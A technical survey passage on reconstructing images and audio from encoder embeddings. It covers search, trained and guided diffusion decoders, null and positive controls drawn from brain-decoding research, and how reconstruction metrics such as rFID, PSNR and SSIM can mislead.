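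Giving a decoder an embedding doesn't guarantee that the image it generates will have the same embedding. When Bordes and colleagues re-encoded their samples, the match was almost perfect for self-supervised encoders such as DINO. It was weaker for an encoder trained on class labels, where the original embedding had a mean rank of 5.65 in closeness to the sample's embedding, among the embeddings of 50,000 validation images.

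OpenAI's unCLIP applies the same approach to CLIP's image embedding. According to *un$^2$CLIP* (2025), OpenAI deliberately made the decoder random so that it could produce many images from one embedding and so reveal what CLIP disregards.

### Adapters for existing image generators

Later decoders reuse public image generators such as Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion runs the diffusion process on a compressed code, which an autoencoder turns into pixels. The researcher keeps the generator's weights frozen and trains only an adapter that feeds the embedding into it.

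One such adapter, IP-Adapter, feeds image features into Stable Diffusion through the route meant for text. In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers, each region of the unfinished picture draws on the vectors that represent the prompt. Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrustCLIP* that IP-Adapter maps CLIP features into the space of those vectors. They found that the resulting pictures closely matched the layout and poses of the originals and showed sensitive details such as apparent age and facial expression. Because an adapter learns the format of particular embeddings, they retrained it for each version of the features they tested.

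ControlNet, another kind of adapter, suits token grids because it preserves positions. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) uses it to invert the last layer before pooling in three image classifiers. In one classifier, this layer outputs a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. *FeatInv* enlarges the grid to 32 by 32 positions, and a small network converts the numbers to the generator's format. A trainable copy of parts of the generator processes the result, and the method adds the copy's output to that of the frozen original. The connecting layers' weights start at zero, so training begins with an unmodified generator and gradually introduces the embedding.

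The researchers also trained a version of the decoder on pooled features, copying the single vector to every position. They re-encoded the generated images and compared the result with the original features. For the classifier ConvNeXt, the median cosine similarity was 0.61 with the grid and 0.18 with the pooled vector. The classifier's top prediction for the original image was among its top five for the reconstruction in 94% of cases with the grid and 42% with the pooled vector.

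The 94% is weak evidence that the encoder retains detail. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the generator only the name and general category of each class as text, ConvNeXt still placed the correct class among its top five for 92% of the pictures. The similarity between grids and the visual match in layout and colour are better evidence. The lower scores for pooled vectors do not measure how much information pooling removed, because those vectors may work poorly with this adapter.

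A pretrained generator has its own limits. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel colour image into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which is one number for every 48 in the original image. Small text can be lost in this compression even if the embedding retains it perfectly.

Diffusion researchers also use "inversion" for a different operation. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses an image and its embedding to compute the noise from which the decoder would regenerate that image. This is useful for editing, because changing the embedding then changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image alone. But the recovered noise carries information from the source image, so a perfect reconstruction does not show what the embedding retains. Shu's alternative to search also needs the source input.

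### Guiding a diffusion model without training

The fourth family combines search with a diffusion model that nobody has trained on the embedding. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, describe a decoder of this type that uses Stable Diffusion. At every step, the program estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

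It runs this estimate through the encoder, measures the squared distance to the target embedding, and computes how a change in $x_t$ would reduce that distance. It then corrects the predicted noise accordingly:

$$\epsilon'=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+w\,\nabla_{x_t}\lVert f(\hat x_0)-z\rVert^2.$$

The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images, and the added term pulls it towards matching the embedding. Shirahama and colleagues rescale the gradient to the same size as the predicted noise and clip extreme values, because large corrections corrupt the image. They also repeat each step by adding noise back and denoising again. They repeat the first five steps 1,000 times each, because these largely determine the layout, and later steps eight times each.

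In a test on 200 photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier as the encoder, the mean squared distance between the generated image's embedding and the target embedding was 8.6 for the guided decoder and 277 for RCDM. The nearest other photograph in the original datasets was 71 away on average, so RCDM's images were typically further from the target than a different real photograph.

The comparison favours the guided decoder because it minimises the distance used to score it, and because Shirahama and colleagues kept the closest image from each run instead of the last one. The encoder was also a classifier trained on labels, the kind for which RCDM had done worst in Bordes and colleagues' check. Human ratings offer some independent support for the guided decoder. Three graduate students scored how similar each picture was to its source, and the guided decoder did better than RCDM, although 17.1%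 of the guided decoder's ratings were "unrecognisable".

The typical failure is an unrealistic picture whose embedding closely matches the target. For example, one generated wolf had malformed anatomy, although its CLIP embedding was very close to the target. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that CLIP may be largely insensitive to anatomy. Alternatively, gradient guidance may have produced a pattern that matches the target embedding without looking natural, as happens in plain search. The picture alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

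Changing the toy block's colour does not affect the distance, so the gradient contains no information about colour. The diffusion model produces a red or blue block at random, with odds that depend on its training pictures. If most of the blocks in those pictures were red, most of the reconstructions would be red.

### What guidance strength changes

In training-free decoders, the guidance strength is the weight $w$ on the distance to the target embedding. If it is too low, the output is a typical picture with little connection to the source. Raising it brings the output's embedding closer to the target, but too high a value makes the picture look less natural.

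Trained diffusion decoders often use another form, classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the condition $c$ and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right].$$

With $w=1$ this is ordinary sampling. Higher values favour images that fit the condition better, roughly as if the program sampled from $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, so the images become more typical of the condition and less varied. Shi and colleagues list figures for ADM, the diffusion model on which RCDM is based, with class labels as the condition. Guidance raised precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) from 0.69 to 0.83 and lowered recall (the share of the variety in real images that the model covers) from 0.63 to 0.53.

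Repeated samples correctly represent the uncertainty an embedding leaves only when $w$ is near 1. Suppose that red and blue blocks are still equally common overall, but 70% of cubes are red. An embedding that records a cube then favours red by 7 to 3. With $w=1$, 70% of the samples are red. With $w=3$, the odds become $7^3$ to $3^3$, or 93% red, and with $w=8$, about 99.9% are red. Someone looking at strongly guided samples would conclude that the embedding determines the colour, when it only makes red somewhat more likely. Bordes and colleagues left out a related technique, classifier guidance, which biases the output towards more probable images and requires labels.

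Guidance can amplify a condition other than the embedding. Neukirch and colleagues also gave their generator a fixed prompt asking for a high-quality, professional image, and their guidance scale controlled the influence of that text. The best setting for token grids was 1.75, and higher values oversaturated the colours and distorted shapes. The best setting for pooled vectors was about 8, because the generator could not produce natural-looking pictures from those vectors unless the prompt had a strong influence. The realism of those pictures comes largely from the generator's prior, so it does not measure paired fidelity.

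### Access and cost

Search and training-free guidance need gradients, so they normally need the encoder's weights. The encoder must also be differentiable. Mahendran and Vedaldi had to rewrite the older descriptors HOG and SIFT as neural networks before inverting them.

Training a decoder requires only pairs of inputs and embeddings. Dosovitskiy and Brox used a trained decoder to invert local binary patterns, a texture descriptor that has no usable gradient. Anyone who can query an encoder can produce these pairs, and someone who obtains embeddings together with the original images already has them. Keeping the encoder's weights secret therefore blocks gradient methods but not trained decoders. With query access, a decoder's user can also re-encode a result and compare it with the target embedding. Text correctors do this repeatedly as they revise a draft.

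Inversion decoders differ in when they need computing time. Shirahama and colleagues cite an estimate of 150 to 1,000 GPU days to train a diffusion model of ADM's type from scratch. Neukirch and colleagues trained each adapter in 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, but every new encoder or layer required another adapter. Generating 10,000 images then took about 12 hours on one GPU, or about four seconds each. The guided decoder needed no training but took about two and a half hours per image. Ignoring differences between the GPUs, an adapter uses less GPU time than the guided decoder after roughly 40 images, even including its training.

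| Family | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over inputs | Encoder weights, for gradients | No training; seconds per image | Noise that matches the embedding; result depends on the starting point |
| One-pass decoder | Pairs only | One training run per encoder and layer; milliseconds per image | Blur with squared error; a confident wrong detail with adversarial loss |
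| Diffusion decoder trained on embeddings | Pairs only | Up to hundreds of GPU days from scratch, or about 100 GPU hours for an adapter; seconds per image | Plausible picture whose embedding misses the target; invented details |
| Training-free guided diffusion | Encoder weights, for gradients, and a pretrained generator | No training; hours per image in Shirahama and colleagues' tests | Close match in the embedding with unrealistic or broken objects |

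## Separating the encoder's information from the decoder's guesses

A modern image generator can turn a caption of a few words into a sharp, plausible photograph. Suppose an embedding conveys only that a picture shows a giraffe on dry grass. A decoder built on such a generator will still draw every patch on the giraffe's coat. Someone who sees that the result resembles the source may conclude that the embedding holds far more information than it does.

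Neuroscientists ran into this problem early because they use the same generators to reconstruct what people see from brain scans. The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain called voxels. In a typical method, a translator (usually a linear regression) predicts the embedding of the viewed picture from voxel activity, and a generator turns that embedding into an image. The scan has the same role as the embedding in an inversion test, so researchers need to know how much of the final image came from the scan.

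### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) tested two methods that combine CLIP embeddings with diffusion models. Both used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of fMRI recordings from people looking at photographs. The researchers shuffled each voxel's values among the test pictures, so that no scan held any information about its own picture. Following the selection rule from one of the original studies, they generated five images and kept the one most similar to the true picture. The results still looked like convincing reconstructions.

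The selection rule was part of the cause because it used the true picture, so information about that picture reached the result without passing through the scan. Five attempts were enough because the dataset has little variety. Its caption embeddings formed about 40 clusters, which the training and test pictures shared, and a single word such as "airplane" or "giraffe" could describe each cluster.

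A linear translator trained on such data can produce little else. Its prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of the embeddings $z_i$ of the $N$ training pictures:

$$\hat z=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i z_i.$$

The scan determines only the weights $m_i$. If the training embeddings lie in a few clusters, the predictions stay close to those clusters whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse, and they warn that it can also affect nonlinear translators. When they removed one cluster from the training data, the predictions for pictures from that cluster fell into other clusters. Almost no predictions passed a stricter test, which required the predicted CLIP embedding to be closer to that of its own test picture than to that of any of the 8,859 training pictures.

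The two methods also did badly on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures fall outside the training categories. Given scans of people looking at simple geometric shapes, they produced realistic images that looked nothing like the shapes. An older method called iCNN, which searches for an image whose features match those predicted from the scan, gave faithful results on both datasets. The scans therefore contained visual detail, which the newer methods had replaced with guesses. Kamitani's laboratory in Kyoto led this study and also helped to develop iCNN, so independent evidence is especially useful.

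### How much of the scan the result needs

Some of that evidence comes from Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, who measured how much of a scan these methods use. They inserted a narrow linear layer, or bottleneck, between the scan and the rest of the system, and retrained the system for each width. One method, Brain-Diffuser, normally uses about 14,000 voxels. With a bottleneck of only 50 numbers, it kept most of its score on all four measures of similarity to the source:

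| Measure | Share of full performance with 50 numbers |
|---|---|
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 100% |
| Similarity of CLIP embeddings | 95% |
| Pixel correlation | 89% |
| DreamSim, a learned measure of perceptual similarity | 75% |

Even the 50 numbers were partly redundant. About 16 independent directions accounted for 95% of their variation, compared with 2,257 for the original scans.

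These figures show how little the method needed, which is different from how much the scans contain. Fifty 32-bit numbers can also hold up to 1,600 bits, not just 50. The SSIM result reflects the measure as much as the method, because SSIM can't be testing fine detail if it doesn't change when the bottleneck discards most of the scan.

Mayo and colleagues recommend reporting a random baseline and a ceiling with every score. For the baseline, they trained the same system on random numbers in place of scans. For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true embeddings of the pictures. The baseline was high and the ceiling surprisingly low, so a better reading of the brain could raise the score only within a narrow range.

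A bottleneck is just as useful in an inversion test. If a decoder scores as well with 16 numbers as with the full embedding, either it can't use the rest of the embedding or the score doesn't measure the details the rest would add.

### What a realistic picture is worth as evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a likelihood ratio. Let $T$ mean that the reconstruction carries information from its source, and $C$ that it passes some test of being convincing. Passing the test multiplies the odds of $T$ by

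$$\Lambda=\frac{P(C\mid T)}{P(C\mid\neg T)}.$$

In their illustration, the test is whether the picture looks realistic. Genuine reconstructions pass 95% of the time and spurious ones pass 90% of the time, because the generator makes everything look realistic. The ratio is $0.95/0.90\approx1.06$, so passing is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to pick out the true source from 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, a ratio of 90. Raising the picture's resolution changes neither ratio.

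The same formula shows how much selection weakens the evidence. Suppose a decoder with no information about the source produces a convincing match once in 50 attempts, and one with that information succeeds 90% of the time. A match on a single attempt has a ratio of $0.9\times50=45$. If the researcher makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best, the chance of a spurious match rises to $1-(49/50)^{20}\approx0.33$, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. A null control must therefore repeat the whole procedure, including any selection, because running the decoder once without the embedding would miss most of this effect.

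### Scores that can mislead

Many studies report pairwise identification, which is how often a reconstruction is closer to its own source than to one other test picture. Chance is 50%, so 75% sounds like good evidence of detail. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated what a method would score if it recovered only the category. Suppose the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and the method is right with probability $q$ when the other picture comes from a different category but has to guess when it comes from the same one. The expected accuracy is

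$$\frac{1}{k}\times0.5+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q.$$

With $q=1$, this is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten, even though the method can't tell apart any two pictures of the same category.

Scores are also misleading when they come from the same model whose features the decoder tried to match. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima's 2024 study of imagined pictures. They ran the study's search using only the CLIP embeddings predicted from the brain scans, and tested the results on ten natural images. Pairwise identification was about 75% accurate in CLIP space but near chance by pixel correlation, and the reconstructions looked very different from their targets.

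The 75% result shows that the predicted embeddings carried some information about the targets, but not that the pictures resembled the targets. The search had pushed each picture towards its predicted embedding in the same space that the researchers then used for scoring. Pixel correlation can err the other way, giving a low score to a picture whose content is correct but slightly out of place. The low pixel score is persuasive here because the pictures also visibly differ from the targets.

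Changing the scorer can reverse a result. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) compiled published scores for reconstructions of imagined pictures in *Seeing Without Seeing*. In tests where chance was nominally 50%, people identified the right target from iCNN reconstructions 66.15% of the time, while an automatic comparison in CLIP space identified it from the same reconstructions 41.72% of the time.

### Controls and the errors they catch

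An inversion test can go wrong in several ways, and no single control catches them all.

| Control | Procedure | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Null control | Swap embeddings between inputs and rerun everything | Crediting the encoder with details that the prior supplied |
| Positive control | Decode a representation known to hold the detail | Blaming the encoder for a weakness of the decoder |
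| Source retrieval | Look for the source among many held-out candidates | Mistaking realism or the right category for paired fidelity |
| Repeated sampling | Decode each embedding many times and keep every result | Treating a lucky or arbitrary detail as recovered |
| Independent scorer | Measure similarity with a model that the decoder did not try to match | Circular scores |
| Test inputs unlike the training data | Hold out whole categories, people or sources | Mistaking recall or classification for recovery |

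For null controls, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much the score drops when the decoder receives the wrong input. In the notation for inversion, with decoder $g$, score $s$ and an embedding $z'$ from another input, the drop is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[s(g(z),x)]-\mathbb E[s(g(z'),x)].$$

The random noise and all other settings stay the same in both runs. In *AVID* (2026), a dataset for reconstructing images that people imagine in response to sound, pairwise identification accuracy in CLIP space was 65.94% with real scans and 50.02% with shuffled ones. Almost all of the margin above chance therefore depended on the real scans.

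The drop alone doesn't show what kind of information the decoder used. If $z'$ comes from a different category, a decoder that recovers only the category will show a large drop. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a second null control that swaps inputs within a category. For a face encoder, this could mean swapping two people of similar age and appearance. A swapped embedding is also a better control than an embedding of zeros. The decoder may never have received zeros in training, so they may produce a broken picture and make the drop look larger than it should.

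Shirakawa and colleagues (2024) ran a positive control, which they call a recovery check, by giving each generator the true embeddings of the target pictures instead of embeddings decoded from brain scans. The text-guided methods still produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, so even perfect decoding would not have made their reconstructions accurate. But iCNN's reconstructions closely resembled the targets.

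Repeated sampling is informative only if the sampler explores the alternatives. Koide-Majima and colleagues' method included a random sampling stage for this purpose, but in the reanalysis, pictures from before and after that stage were practically identical because its random steps were extremely small. Agreement among samples from that stage would therefore not have shown how certain a detail was. Complete runs, which also involved random cropping, gave noticeably different pictures from the same scan.

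Such controls are still uncommon in brain decoding. Zhang and colleagues compared ten studies of imagined pictures against their proposed reporting checklist. One study reported a null control that a reader could fully check, and five did so in part. None reported a recovery check or measured how much the structure of the training and test data overlapped.

### Faint faces and a verdict of zero information

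*Do You Remember?* (Yu, Zheng and Yu, July 2026), a vision-language study, shows why both null and positive controls need careful interpretation. The researchers converted face images into 1,024 tokens and fed them to a language model they had fine-tuned to write skin assessments. They then trained a diffusion decoder to reconstruct each image from the language model's internal vectors at the image positions. The first reconstructions showed blurred facial outlines, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had kept the rough structure of the face.

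Yu and colleagues later trained separate decoders of the same design on the vectors entering the language model and on its internal vectors. The decoders produced clear faces from the input vectors but pure noise from the internal ones. The researchers now attributed the earlier outlines to the decoder's prior and concluded that the internal vectors held "approximately zero recoverable visual information".

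Their explanation of the outlines is plausible. A decoder trained only on faces can draw a face whatever its input, and swapping the vectors between images would have tested this directly. But the same reasoning casts doubt on the second conclusion. If the internal vectors were useless, a properly trained diffusion decoder should have learned to ignore them and generate a typical face. Even shuffled brain scans gave plausible photographs. An output of pure noise suggests that the decoder failed to learn its prior, a failure of training or sampling.

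The clear faces from the input vectors are a positive control for the decoder's design, but they don't show that training succeeded on the internal vectors, whose scale and structure can be very different. Glytsos and McFee faced a similar mismatch when they replaced a music generator's text input with audio embeddings. They initialized the new input layer close to zero, which made training more stable.

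Yu and colleagues also report evidence that some visual signal survived. During the language model's training, they added a small loss term that compared its internal vectors with the original image vectors, and this term fell. Their experiment shows that one decoder design could not use these vectors under one training procedure, but a failed reconstruction sets no upper limit on what the vectors retain. Rescaling the vectors, or training a simple regression from them back to the original image vectors, would be an easy next test.

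### How much any decoder must guess

Controls measure how much a particular decoder guesses. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, derive limits that apply to every decoder. They work mainly on medical scans and satellite images, but their theory covers any continuous encoder $f$ with a bounded error added to its output. The error could come from rounding a stored embedding, for example. If the error is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the inputs that could have produced an observed embedding $z$ form the feasible set

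$$F_z=\{x\in\mathcal M:\lVert f(x)-z\rVert<\varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of realistic inputs. Let $D$ be the largest distance between two members of this set, $x$ and $x'$. For any reconstruction $\hat x$, the triangle inequality gives

$$D=\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert x-\hat x\rVert+\lVert\hat x-x'\rVert.$$

The reconstruction must therefore be at least $D/2$ from one of the two. Either could be the true source, so no decoder can guarantee a smaller error, however good its prior.

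If a reconstruction is realistic and its embedding matches $z$ to within the error, it belongs to the feasible set, so its distance from the source also has an upper limit of $D$. This limits the size of any detail the decoder can invent. The limit doesn't apply when the reconstruction's embedding fails to match $z$, which is a reason to re-encode reconstructions.

The toy blocks from the previous section show both limits. Red and blue, the two colours that fit the embedding, are $D=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. Purple is $D/2\approx0.71$ from each. A decoder that returns only realistic blocks has an error of either 0 or 1.41.

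Iagaru and colleagues also prove that a decoder will invent details for some sources if its outputs are realistic, match the embedding and barely vary between samples. These false details can have any size below $D/2$. The result does not apply to a decoder that sometimes returns red and sometimes blue, because its samples span the whole feasible set.

One experiment reduced handwritten digits to 12 by 12 pixels and trained networks to restore them to 28 by 28, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, the network produced no false strokes in the first 100 test digits, including the kinds left out of training. As noise increased, more digits became compatible with the same small image, and false strokes became larger and more common.

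To estimate $D$, an auditor can search a large collection of images for pairs whose embeddings both lie within the error of the target. Two clearly different faces with matching embeddings would prove that the embedding does not determine the face. Finding no such pair proves little, because a larger collection might contain one. The auditor must also measure distance on the detail in question, since changing the name on a badge barely affects the average difference over a whole photograph.

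### An audit of audio encoders

Glytsos and McFee's October 2026 audit applied several of these controls to music. They tested the sound classifiers VGGish and ConvNeXt, as well as CLAP and EnCodec. For the decoder, they used Stable Audio Open, a text-to-audio diffusion model, and replaced its text input with each encoder's embeddings. They fine-tuned it separately for each kind of embedding, using the same pretrained weights and training procedure each time. Each run took about 36 hours on four GPUs. They used a guidance weight of 1 so as not to amplify the embedding's influence.

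The data consisted of 219,810 training tracks, 26,190 validation tracks and 26,367 test tracks, with no artist in more than one group, so a decoder can't score well by memorizing an artist's sound. The researchers removed the vocals from every track because the generator was trained on instrumental music and sound effects. The audit therefore doesn't test whether the embeddings retain singing.

Glytsos and McFee tested source retrieval by comparing each five-second reconstruction with all 26,367 test clips and recording how often its source ranked first or in the top ten. They also ran a music-tagging model on each source and its reconstruction, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tags they shared.

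| Embedding | Numbers per clip | Source ranked first | Source in top ten | Tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGish | about 800 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.733 |
| CLAP, whole clip | 512 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.751 |
| CLAP, each second | 2,560 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.771 |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies averaged | about 12,700 | 0.094 | 0.201 | 0.799 |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept | about 89,000 | 0.352 | 0.539 | 0.812 |
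| EnCodec | 96,000 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.847 |

VGGish's score of 0.004 is low, but it is about 100 times chance, which is $1/26{,}367$, or about 0.00004. The decoder ranked the right source first for about 105 clips, compared with one expected from guessing. VGGish embeddings therefore carry information about the particular recording beyond what the prior supplies.

The decoder is still far from recovering the original recording. Its 0.4% accuracy is what it would get by narrowing each source down to 250 similar clips and then guessing. Knowing the instruments and general style could be enough to narrow it that far. The reconstructions from VGGish and CLAP are consistent with this, since they often kept the texture and mix of instruments but missed the exact pitch or timing. However, the decoder must have identified some clips much more precisely than others, because guessing within a group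 of 250 would put the source in the top ten 4% of the time, and the actual rate was 2.1%.

Tag overlap separates the encoders much less clearly than first-place retrieval does. From VGGish to EnCodec, the retrieval rate rises more than 200-fold, while tag overlap rises only from 0.733 to 0.847. Two different pieces for piano and strings can share most of their tags. The paper gives no tag overlap for unrelated tracks, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.733 a decoder could achieve by generating typical instrumental music.

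The audit has no run with shuffled embeddings. This hardly matters for retrieval, because randomly reassigning the reconstructions to sources would give an average success rate of exactly $1/26{,}367$, but it does matter for the similarity scores. Glytsos and McFee compared those scores with the similarity of 200,000 random pairs of different source clips, and most reconstructions were closer to their source than the paired clips were to each other. However, a bland, average-sounding reconstruction can be closer to every clip than two real clips are to each other. A run with shuffled embeddings would have shown how much of the similarity came from this blandness.

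EnCodec was the positive control because its designers trained it to preserve the waveform. The shared decoder scored 0.894 on EnCodec's embeddings, which shows that it can use detailed embeddings. EnCodec's own decoder scored 1.000, so the shared decoder lost some of the available information, although it also lacked a volume-scaling value that EnCodec normally supplies. Both scores use a similarity measure from the music generator's autoencoder. This measure is independent of the encoders under test but not of the shared decoder.

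Embedding size doesn't explain all the differences. When ConvNeXt's frequency positions are kept separate, its embedding has almost as many numbers as EnCodec's, but its retrieval rate is less than half as high. Comparisons within one encoder are easier to interpret because the weights and training data stay the same. Averaging ConvNeXt's seven frequency positions cut first-place retrieval from 0.352 to 0.094, so much of the information that identified a recording was probably in the differences between frequencies.

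The low scores for CLAP and VGGish are harder to interpret. EnCodec gives the decoder 750 vectors in time order, so success with EnCodec doesn't show that the decoder can reconstruct a whole clip from a single vector. A closer positive control would be an autoencoder trained to compress each clip into 512 numbers. If the shared decoder could identify recordings from those numbers but not from CLAP's, the difference would more likely be due to what CLAP retains.

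## How much image detail general-purpose vision encoders keep

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a vision encoder trained to recognise what a picture shows also keeps fine detail. Engineers often assume that it doesn't, and the paper quotes an earlier description of such encoders as ones that "emphasize high-level semantics while downplaying low-level details". Zheng and colleagues tested this because they wanted to replace the compressed code used by generators such as Stable Diffusion with the token grid of a frozen encoder. This is possible only if a decoder can turn the grid back into a sharp picture.

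### Realistic pictures from frozen encoders

Zheng and colleagues chose three encoders with different training objectives. DINOv2 learns from images alone, by matching its outputs for different views of a picture. SigLIP2 learns largely from captions. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. For a 256-by-256-pixel image, each encoder produced 256 vectors of 768 numbers. They trained a one-pass decoder for each encoder with a mixture of pixel error, perceptual loss and adversarial loss. For comparison they used SD-VAE, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, whose encoder learned to reconstruct images.

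| Encoder | Reconstruction FID (lower is better) | Accuracy of a linear classifier on the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three frozen encoders scored better than SD-VAE on reconstruction, and the classifier also recognised objects far better from their embeddings than from SD-VAE's. With DINOv2, a larger decoder improved the reconstruction score from 0.58 to 0.49 (lower is better). The size of the encoder made little difference.

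The frozen encoders did better than SD-VAE, but SD-VAE's code is much smaller. It contains one number for every 48 colour values in the image, whereas each token grid contains as many numbers as there are colour values. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the encoders keep as much detail as their token grids could hold.

### Why FID can't show that the detail is right

FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images. A classifier called Inception converts every image into a list of features. For each set, a program then computes the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how they vary together. The distance is

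$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

Reconstruction FID, or rFID, compares a set of original images with the set of their reconstructions. Zheng and colleagues used the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, as the originals.

The rFID formula does not compare each reconstruction with its own source. If a decoder returned a perfect copy of the wrong photograph every time, using each photograph once, the set of reconstructions would be identical to the set of originals and rFID would be zero. The score is also insensitive to plausible errors, such as a Representation Autoencoder turning a grey Christmas hat red.

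Two common measures do compare each reconstruction with its source. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic form of the mean squared pixel error (MSE). For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

decibels (dB). At 20 dB the typical error is 25.5 levels out of 255, and every further 6 dB halves it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, $x$ and $y$:

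$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. Identical images score 1.

These measures can disagree sharply with rFID. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare their system, RAEv2, with others that rebuild images from pretrained encoders. One version of RAEv2 had a slightly better rFID than another system, DINO-Tok (0.299 compared with 0.32). But its PSNR was 22.58 dB, compared with 28.54 dB for DINO-Tok, so its squared error was about four times as large.

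### How the layer changes the answer

Singh and colleagues studied DINOv3-L, a self-supervised encoder with 24 layers. Earlier Representation Autoencoders used only the last layer. RAEv2 instead sums the vectors from the last $K$ layers at each position, so the grid stays the same size for any $K$. The encoder stays frozen, and each $K$ has its own decoder.

| Layers added together | PSNR (dB) | Typical pixel error, out of 255 | SSIM | rFID |
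|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 18.93 | 29 | – | 0.602 |
| Last 2 | 19.44 | 27 | 0.502 | 0.532 |
| Last 4 | 20.50 | 24 | 0.545 | 0.435 |
| Last 7 | 22.58 | 19 | 0.626 | 0.299 |
| Last 23 | 27.04 | 11 | 0.806 | 0.185 |
| Last 23, decoder trained on more images | 29.13 | 9 | 0.863 | 0.158 |

Images reconstructed from DINOv3-L's last layer alone have about the same rFID as SD-VAE's, although the typical pixel is off by 29 levels. They keep the layout and main colours but lose much of the texture. Using nearly all the layers cuts the pixel error by more than half. A frozen encoder trained without any reconstruction objective therefore computes embeddings that preserve a good deal of low-level detail, but much less of it can be recovered from the last layer alone.

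A PSNR of 18.93 dB is still well above what a blank image would score. *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows four examples in which a mismatched decoder produced nearly uniform images that scored between 10.8 and 14.4 dB.

Recognition tests would not have revealed the difference between layers. A linear classifier identified the objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.39% accuracy when trained on the last layer of DINOv3-L, and with 85.24% accuracy when trained on the sum of 23 layers. Classification accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either embedding, although one exposes far more of the photograph.

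Singh and colleagues also used the embeddings to predict video frames for a robot navigating outdoors. When they used only the last layer, the number of windows on a building could change from one predicted frame to the next. Including earlier layers reduced this flickering. Some of it may come from the model that predicts the frames, but one would expect flickering if the last layer encodes that a building has windows but not how many.

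The early layers matter most for reconstruction. When Du and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the input of a decoder trained on all 23, losing a single early layer could lower reconstruction quality by up to 3 dB. They also estimated each layer's average contribution across many combinations of layers, and the five earliest contributed most.

The decoder affects reconstruction quality as much as the layer does. Du and colleagues gave the same vectors, from one middle layer of DINOv3-L, to three decoders. A decoder trained on all 23 layers together scored 14.31 dB, one trained on a set of seven layers scored 17.50 dB, and one trained on random selections of layers scored 25.13 dB. Someone who had tried only the first decoder might have concluded that the layer retained almost no image detail.

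The figure for the last layer may also be too low because RAEv2 adds random noise to the embeddings while training its decoders. The noise prepares the decoders for imperfect embeddings from an image generator, but it also makes them less precise. An auditor who wants to know what the last layer retains would train a decoder without the noise and on as many images as possible. Extra training images alone raised the 23-layer result by 2 dB.

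Du and colleagues' results again show that rFID can rank a more faithful inversion as worse. With all 23 layers as input, their best decoder for single layers had a higher PSNR than the standard decoder (27.52 compared with 27.04 dB) and a higher SSIM, so its pictures were closer to their sources. But its rFID was more than twice as high, which would make it look like the worse inversion.

### The training objective: SigLIP and SigLIP2

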